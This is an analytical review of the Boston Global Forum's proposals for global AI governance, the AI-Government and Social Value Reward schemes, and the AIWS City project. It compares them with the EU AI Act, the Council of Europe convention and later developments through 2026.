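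Von der Leyen and Lambrinidis propose starting even smaller, with an agreement between the EU and the US that other democracies could use as a "blueprint". Lambrinidis worries that surveillance grows by small steps that each sound reasonable, until people have consented to losing their privacy. Lambrinidis also says "I dread to think who might" write the rules if democracies don't.

Lambrinidis also describes the most concrete rules in the book, those of the EU's draft AI law. The law sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The top level, which is banned, includes social scoring, manipulation through subliminal techniques and, with narrow exceptions, live face recognition in public places. High-risk uses, such as credit scoring, sorting job applications or assisting a judge, need good data, records, risk management and human oversight. Unlike "Ethics in AI", these rules are specific enough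 that two officials who disagreed about whether a product complied would know what they were disagreeing about.

Lagumdžija draws on nuclear history to argue for creating an International Artificial Intelligence Agency now, without a ten-year delay like the one before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission, which the UN disbanded in 1952 as the Cold War deepened. The IAEA followed in 1957 under its own treaty, and by Lagumdžija's count 171 of the 193 UN members belong to it.

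The IAEA's history shows that rival powers can create a technical agency during an arms race. But its inspectors check nuclear material, which, unlike software, is scarce and measurable. An AI agency would be more likely to succeed if it counted advanced chips and data centres. Lagumdžija doesn't mention inspections. He adapts the IAEA's description of itself as a "forum for scientific and technical cooperation", but such a forum couldn't collect the evidence needed for the sanctions he also wants.

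Ozoliņa and Kļaviņš want the UN to take the lead. They fear that large companies will squeeze out small ones, that countries with weak technology sectors will fall into a poverty trap, and that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor states. Their programme includes school courses, research open to poorer countries, diplomats who understand the technology and more women in AI projects. Their proposal takes developing countries more seriously than the others do. But they base it on the UN's "moral obligation" while conceding that people have almost lost faith in international organisations. The UN can't do much that its powerful members oppose, and the US and China both have a veto in the Security Council.

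### Who would enforce it

The Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance from chapter 1 becomes a World Alliance in chapter 2, where it is the "global authority" that enforces the accord. The two names suggest different memberships, and neither chapter has rules for joining or voting. An alliance of democracies would have no legal authority over states outside it, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

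The contributors also disagree about punishment. Lagumdžija's outline of the accord includes "sanctioning" governments, companies and non-profits that violate it or the Social Contract. Choucri's draft includes penalties for companies, but the end note to the same chapter says "punishments" "do not work". Many technology firms are larger than most countries, so Choucri asks who there would be to punish, and recommends building a broad base of support first.

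Suppose a state outside the alliance buys face recognition software from a company in a member state, uses it to identify people at a peaceful protest, and then arrests them.

Choucri's preamble leaves implementation to national authorities, in this case the government that ordered the arrests. Campaigners might report the case, but the scientific committee couldn't examine the system without that government's permission. There may be no violation of Nemitz's technical principles, since the software worked. Lagumdžija's agency could call for sanctions, but the state's allies could ignore them. The alliance could do little to the state directly except restrict trade.

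The alliance could do more about the supplier. The company has offices, bank accounts and customers in member states, so their courts could fine it or stop it from exporting the software. This partly answers Choucri's question about whom to punish, because even a firm larger than most countries is smaller than the US and the EU together. The state might then buy similar software from a non-member, so the measure would work only as long as the alliance's companies had a clear technical lead.

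### The September 2021 Policy Lab

The Forum and Club de Madrid discussed the accord at an online Policy Lab on 7–9 September 2021, two months after the book came out. Three committees prepared papers for the event. Nemitz led the international law committee, whose members were Choucri, Eva Kaili and Danilo Türk, president of Club de Madrid.

*The elements & process for an international legal framework* (2021), a paper by Club de Madrid and the Boston Global Forum, makes a better case for an accord than anything in the book. Like Nemitz, it argues for binding law, because ethics codes can't be enforced and companies that follow them lose out to free riders. National laws aren't enough, it adds, because AI crosses borders. The committee wanted an agreement with procedures for reporting, settling disputes and, under certain conditions, acting directly against companies. It named the Law of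 the Sea and the IAEA's treaties as models, and suggested that the UN Secretary-General run the process with a group of lead states.

The most original idea is "governability", a state's ability to govern without AI undermining it. The committee thought China and Russia might share this concern, which could lead to a broader agreement on rights. It is plausible that they share it, since no government wants to lose control of its country. But an authoritarian government may count silencing critics as part of governing, and it could agree to governability without agreeing to broader rights. The evidence about Russia is also weak. The committee cites Vladimir Putin's support for limits on AI, but its source is a news item about an interview in which a bank's voice assistant asked Putin about AI politicians.

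The Lab didn't produce a treaty text. According to its final report, Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's *Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies* (2021), participants favoured "small but important steps", above all between Europe and the US. The report calls Choucri's framework "a significant start" and includes it as an annex. The book's influence on the meeting is therefore documented, but the book's publisher organised the meeting and many of the book's contributors spoke there.

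The Lab also launched a Global Alliance for Digital Governance, a third version of the name. It was a much weaker body than the alliance in the book, because it would campaign for the rules instead of enforcing them. Boston Global Forum's *Global Alliance for Digital Governance official launched and discussed* (2021) describes its job as connecting think tanks, "influencers", experts and citizens who would help to build international law. A week later, Boston Global Forum's *GADG begins with Global Law and Accord in AI and Digital spheres* (2021) listed the G7 governments, the European Commission and the UN among the "resources" the alliance hoped to coordinate, which does not make them members.

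In the Michael Dukakis Institute's *In Advance of International Parley, New Book Pushes for Global Accords* (2021), Nguyen says the book and the Lab brought prominent leaders together for the first time to lay the groundwork for global AI accords. But governments had adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, already had a committee exploring a treaty. The committee's chair, Gregor Strojin, spoke at the Lab.

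### What governments have agreed since

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and keeps the levels of risk that Lambrinidis described. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and breaking them can bring a fine of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so it puts into practice the idea of enforcing rules through firms. It wouldn't stop the supplier in the example above, though, because it doesn't forbid selling a banned system abroad, and separate EU export controls cover only some surveillance technology. The Commission published the Act's basic design in April 2021, before the book existed, so the book can't have inspired it.

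The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closest to the proposed accord. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the US, the UK and the EU signed on the first day. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and countries outside Europe can join. Nguyen and Patterson suggested roughly this route, beginning with democracies. The convention is also soft in some of the ways Nemitz warned about. Each party chooses how to apply it to private companies, national defence is exempt, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Nemitz had valued the Council partly because Russia belonged to it, but the Council expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

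In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles Choucri's scientific committee, but it assesses published research and doesn't review new products or issue directives. Its scope excludes military AI. The UN need not have taken the idea from the book, since its own climate panel, created in 1988, was an obvious model. Neither the AI panel nor the Dialogue is the convention or the specialised agency that the Forum wanted.

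The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by companies and has little in common with the Forum's accord. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Choucri also included independent audits among the tasks for companies, but wanted common rules backed by penalties.

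The US-China talks in Shenzhen in November 2026 fit Nemitz's prediction best. President Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", and China said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Nemitz expected democracies and non-democracies to share principles like human control, which is close to the Lab's "governability" but still far from a binding rule. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

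## Government, economy and the digital city in AI World Society

The accord deals with relations between states. Chapter 8, an earlier Forum brief written by Nguyen and nine co-authors for the 2019 G7 summit, describes what a single state could do with AI. Their model combines AI-Government, which would change how the state works, with AI-Citizen, which would give people more say in it and reward them for contributing to society.

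### AI-Government and its data centre

The core of AI-Government is a National Decision Making and Data Center, which the brief calls the "brain" of the system. It would collect data from ministries, regional governments, towns and schools, and use it to run automated public services, advise officials and evaluate their performance. The services range from health care and legal help to tourism, farming and public finance. Humans would still govern, but the centre would give them "an objective basis" for providing services and judging officials.

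The safeguards are more concrete than most of the Forum's early work. Anyone who received an unfavourable automated decision could appeal to a human and demand a full explanation of how the program works, its purpose and its effects. An audit centre would check whether AI systems followed the rules and help judges and legislators understand the systems.

The data centre would both advise officials and evaluate them, which could discourage them from disagreeing with it. Suppose it recommends refusing someone a disability benefit, and the person appeals. The official who hears the appeal knows that the centre also rates officials, so agreeing with it is the safer choice. Local offices would have a reason to send false figures, because they would supply some of the data by which the centre judged them. The brief proposes that AI programs and the data they collect be open to audit, which could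 catch such figures. But it doesn't propose keeping appeals out of the evaluations, so the official would still be under pressure to agree with the centre.

It also doesn't explain why the data need to be in one place, where a single break-in could expose the whole country's data. Since 2001, public agencies in Estonia have kept their own records and exchanged them as needed through a shared system, X-Road. That arrangement would fit better with the Social Contract's principle that communities control their own data.

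An index would rank countries on nine factors, such as transparency, integrity and citizen participation. One factor is progress in building AI-Government, so a country with excellent services but no national data centre would lose points.

### Social Value Reward

The brief refers to "four systems" for AI-Citizen but names only three. A support centre would give people unbiased information for their decisions. A channel named AI-Citizen Voice would collect their views on policies and public bodies, and help them organise. Social Value Reward would record and reward their contributions to society.

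The record would be a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that old entries are hard to alter. The government could not read it or add to it. "Civic-minded" non-governmental organisations would hand out the rewards, and nobody could use the system to punish. Citizens could also rate the leaders of governments, companies and other organisations.

A retired nurse, for example, might spend her Saturdays teaching neighbours to book medical appointments online. She would enter her hours in the record. A health charity would then check them, judge her work by the system's standards for dedication, innovation and creativity, and give her a reward. The brief does not specify how the charity would check the hours or whether the reward would be money, a discount or a certificate.

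Now Mai applies for a flat, and the landlord asks to see her record. She gets the flat ahead of a neighbour who spent those Saturdays nursing a sick husband and recorded nothing. The neighbour loses out even though nobody has punished her. To prevent this, the system would need to bar landlords, employers and lenders from asking for the record. The ban on government access has the same gap, since an official who can't open the record could ask Mai to show it. A government could also influence the rewards by deciding which organisations may operate.

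The Forum says the system would comply with the EU's privacy law. But that law often lets people demand the deletion of their data, which a blockchain makes difficult. Designers can avoid this problem by storing personal details in an ordinary database and putting only a coded reference on the blockchain, but citizens would then have to trust whoever runs the database.

### How different is it from social credit?

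According to the brief, Social Value Reward "stands in sharp contrast" to China's social credit system, "a mechanism of state control". Chinese courts and agencies keep blacklists, which can stop people who ignore court judgments from buying plane or fast-train tickets. China doesn't give every citizen a single national score, though many people believe it does. Some cities have run their own schemes, such as Rongcheng, which gave residents points and offered high scorers perks like cheaper heating.

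Social Value Reward is clearly different from the blacklists and closer to Rongcheng's perks. The main difference from the perks is that charities would decide instead of the city.

The 2019 design keeps the promised difference from China, at least on paper, but the Social Contract, written 17 months later, removes much of it. The contract's plan to monitor and evaluate individuals omits the bans on government access and punishment. Under the contract, governments would also recognise citizens' good work as "value" that citizens could exchange for money, products or services, which governments can't do without knowing who did the work. The Forum could have kept the difference by copying the two bans from chapter 8 into chapter 1.

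### The economic and technical chapters

Cerf's chapter is titled "A People-Centered Economy", a phrase that the Social Contract also uses, but it contains very little economics. Cerf tells the history of the internet and warns that the harm from an invention may take decades to appear. He suggests limiting abuse through technical barriers, laws with penalties, and social pressure. He also wants international agreements on the misuse of machine learning.

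Cerf's main example is a program that recognises a picture of a cat but labels it a fire truck after someone changes a few pixels. He attributes this to "generative adversarial networks", but he is describing an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a program misclassify it. A generative adversarial network is a pair of programs trained together, one to produce fake images and the other to tell them from real ones. Cerf's warning is still sound, and it applies to the automated services in AI-Government. But he doesn't discuss wages, ownership or how to share wealth, so his speech can't serve as the economic basis of the Forum's programme.

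In chapter 18, Pentland argues that prosperity depends on contact with unfamiliar people and ideas. In a large European metropolitan area, neighbourhoods with more varied amenities attracted more varied visitors and grew faster. This diversity accounted for up to half the variation in growth, even after controlling for population density, central location and housing prices. In a sample of 100,000 people from a middle-income country, those with more diverse contacts earned more.

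These are correlations, and a growing neighbourhood may attract new kinds of shops. Pentland has better evidence from high-speed rail in China. When a line linked a city with few information technology firms to one with many, more such firms started up in the first city. But planners may choose routes to cities they already expect to grow, so the rail line may not have caused the increase.

Pentland also describes a contest in which 160 research teams tried to predict how the lives of 4,242 at-risk children would turn out, using 12,943 measurements of each child and family. Pentland's team had the most accurate models for half of the outcomes, but they were only slightly better than a simple four-factor model. Neighbourhoods were much better predictors. Economists led by Raj Chetty found that the few blocks around a child's home predicted 71% of the variation in later financial outcomes,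 and a lottery that moved some families showed that part of the effect was causal.

The comparison makes the neighbourhood data look somewhat better than it is, since averaging over an area evens out differences in individual luck. Pentland's chapter still makes a good case for using local statistics to plan transport, amenities and training, but a poor one for a national centre that collects everything, because thousands of facts about each child added so little.

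Pearl's case against learning from data alone also creates a problem for the data centre, although he doesn't discuss government. Suppose the centre ranks hospitals by their death rates. The best hospital could come last because it takes the sickest patients. Adding more death records wouldn't fix the ranking. The centre would need a model of what causes deaths, and officials could reasonably disagree about what to put in it. The centre's "objective basis" for judging officials would therefore depend on human assumptions, which the centre should publish.

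In an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, Pearl argued that even a program searching for causes should begin with what people know about causal reasoning. He wrote that finding a needle in a haystack is probably impossible "if you haven't seen a needle before". Language models have since become good at many causal questions. But they learned from text in which people had already explained causes, so their success doesn't show that raw observations are enough.

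In chapter 19, Pentland predicts that the internet will grow from a way to communicate into an "interledger", a network of linked digital ledgers for payments, trade, taxes and contracts. Governments and large companies were already building parts of this network. Singapore's Project Ubin had tested payments in several currencies and more than a dozen other uses, including insurance and trade finance. Linked ledgers would make trade cheaper and fraud easier to detect. They could also let a government track every purchase a person makes, which Pentland warns would raise privacy concerns far greater than current ones.

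Pentland therefore proposes a "digital Bretton Woods", after the 1944 conference that set the rules for the postwar monetary system. It would set standards for auditing and governing the ledgers while leaving room for local differences. This chapter supports the Forum's call for international rules more than any other economic or technical chapter, because a payment between two countries can't work unless both accept the same standard. The Boston Global Forum later advertised a conference at MIT under that name. But not all governments have moved in the direction Pentland expected. In January 2025, President Trump barred US agencies from issuing a central bank digital currency, which Pentland had thought would be one of the main forces driving the change.

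Damodaran's essay on culture supports the programme more loosely. He hopes that AI will take over the dull parts of creative work and introduce people, with their consent, to art from distant cultures. His model is the online advertisement "if you like that you will love this". Such systems usually recommend more of what someone already likes, so they would need a different design to introduce people to unfamiliar art. He also cites a warning that AI may shift creative work from people to algorithms, but he doesn't explain how artists who lose work would earn a living.

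### AIWS City and its currency

AIWS City was supposed to put these ideas into practice. In chapter 23, Nguyen describes a virtual city in which each citizen would have a "digital home" with storage, software and data. The city would also have a university, a market for ethical products, an internet museum named after Cerf, a business incubator and virtual tours of the world's great buildings.

Its citizens would live by the AIWS Value System, which honours inventions, new ideas, art and voluntary acts that improve the lives of ordinary people. It also honours acts that promote the Social Contract's values. Giving others access to one's data counts as a voluntary act. Rewarding people for their data is risky, because the poorest people would have the most reason to give up their privacy.

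The rewards would come in a cryptocurrency, "Crypto-AIWS-Rewards", which citizens could exchange for goods and services. Nguyen wants it to help artists, reformers and innovators whose work benefits society but pays badly. It is a real problem that such work is underpaid, and he sensibly treats the currency as an experiment. But shops will accept the currency only if they can spend it or exchange it for ordinary money, and Nguyen doesn't say who would pay for that.

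The currency would also have to both measure what people have done for society and work as money, and these purposes conflict. If Mai can spend her rewards at a shop, the shopkeeper ends up holding them without having taught anyone, so a person's balance no longer shows what they have contributed. A record that nobody can transfer would be a better measure, but Mai couldn't buy groceries with it.

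The digital city could be used to test a currency, a market or a university course. It would be a weak test of AI-Government or the Social Contract, because people would join by choice and could leave at any time. It would also have no taxes, police or courts, where most hard conflicts between citizens and the state arise.

### From Phan Thiet to Nha Trang

The Forum first wanted to pair the virtual city with a real place, NovaWorld Phan Thiet, a resort development on the coast of Vietnam. In March 2021, the Michael Dukakis Institute's *UN Centennial to be marked by creation of a "Distinguished City"* (2021) announced a plan to combine the two in honour of the UN's first century. Damodaran chaired the launch discussion. The speakers included the chairman of Nova Group, the developer, according to the Institute's *The United Nations 2045 Roundtable*. An association with the UN would have been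 useful publicity for a property company, whether or not the digital city succeeded.

The first phase of AIWS City was due to open on 9 September 2021, but it is unclear whether it did. By December the focus had moved to Nha Trang, a larger resort city in Khanh Hoa province. Boston Global Forum's *AIWS City connects Nha Trang to Boston, Stockholm, and Tokyo* (2021) presented AIWS City as a link between those places, guided by six "anchors" such as enlightened law, education and economic innovation. The forum's *Building Nha Trang Khanh Hoa in becoming a global enlightenment city* (2023) later described AIWS City as a symbol of a wider programme that included a music house and a concert every New Year's Day.

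The Forum signed a memorandum with the Khanh Hoa government in May 2024, and the main project after that was a film park. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Nha Trang Film Park* describes a centre where people would learn to make short films with AI tools. It lists "business communities" in the US and Vietnam as investors, without naming a company or a sum. At a meeting on 12 May 2025, when the park was still being planned, provincial leaders promised to cooperate, according to Boston Global Forum's *Khanh Hoa Leaders Welcome AIWS Film Park Project in Nha Trang* (2025).

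The company Tram Huong Khanh Hoa supported the Forum's September 2020 policy meeting. Its chairman, Nguyen Van Tuong, spoke there about a "Nha Trang Innovation Village" where international experts would gather. Company representatives also attended the 2025 meeting on the film park. The company is thus a long-standing supporter, but neither account includes evidence that it paid for AIWS City or invested in the park.

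The Boston Global Forum's *Vietnam Trip Highlights* reports that the Forum held a dinner at an "AIWS House" in Nha Trang in August 2025. The venue gives the project some physical presence, but it is far from a city with its own university, market and currency.

Vietnam is also a difficult place to test the Forum's political ideas because it is a one-party state. The most senior official at the 2025 meeting was the head of the provincial Communist Party committee. Social Value Reward depends on organisations that are independent of the government, and the Social Contract depends on free expression and political participation. A film park needs none of these, which may be why it has been easier to discuss. Nguyen went further in September 2024, proposing in the newspaper *Tuoi Tre* that Vietnam adopt the AIWS model, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute. Under his proposal, the system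 of government would encourage "honesty, responsibility, and kindness", although the 2019 brief had excluded the government from that task.

### Later books and programmes

The Boston Global Forum has reused the book's ideas under new names. AI-Government's apparent successor is AIWS Government 24/7, for which the Forum unveiled a logo and poster in December 2024. A year later, the Forum's *BGF Conference* (2025) announced that a meeting at Harvard in May 2026 would aim to "realize" the system for the United States. *America at 250* (2026), the Forum's account of that meeting, covers trust in AI, film and a new declaration, but doesn't mention Government 24/7.

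The idea of a digital currency may also have a successor. Dukakis chairs a board that is to issue "esteemed digital assets", according to Boston Global Forum's *Governor Michael Dukakis Chairs AIWS Asset Board to Issue Esteemed Digital Assets*. Weldon (2025) lists these assets and the Social Contract among the products of AIWS in an article for an association of risk managers.

The best of the newer ideas is the AIWS Trust Rating, which would rate AI systems instead of people or governments. In the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI Impact Summit India 2026*, the Forum proposes to judge each system for a particular use, such as health care or education, based on tests, audits and its record of incidents. The ratings would change as the systems did. Rating systems avoids the worst problem in the Social Contract, the scoring of individuals, and a hospital could use the ratings when choosing software.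 The Forum wants to try the idea in Boston and Nha Trang.

A companion scheme, AIWS Trust Infrastructure, covers what happens after a system does harm, including how to correct the error and compensate the victim. Its AIWS Tribunal, which resembles the "AIWS International Court" that the Forum promised in 2018, would mediate and arbitrate disputes. Arbitration normally requires both sides' consent, so a company could refuse unless a law or contract obliged it to take part.

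The later books focus more on the Forum's own history and its two home countries. *From the Massachusetts Miracle to the Age of Global Enlightenment* is about Dukakis, who was governor during the economic revival named in the title. Another book covers 30 years of partnership between Vietnam and the US, "from Nha Trang to Boston", according to Boston Global Forum's *The AI World Society Book and Nguyen Anh Tuan Honored*. Dukakis and Nguyen wrote the latest, *America at 250: A Beacon for the AI Age*, which the Forum introduced at the Harvard meeting as a "practical blueprint". It looks to the United States to lead a trusted order for AI, whereas *Remaking the World* was oriented toward the UN's centenary.

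In May 2026 the Boston Global Forum (2026) renamed AI World Society the AI Wisdom Society, keeping the initials AIWS. Its list of continuing programmes includes the Social Contract, Government 24/7, the trust schemes and the film park, but not AIWS City. The Forum's website menu still has an entry for the city, now paired with the rebuilding of Ukraine.
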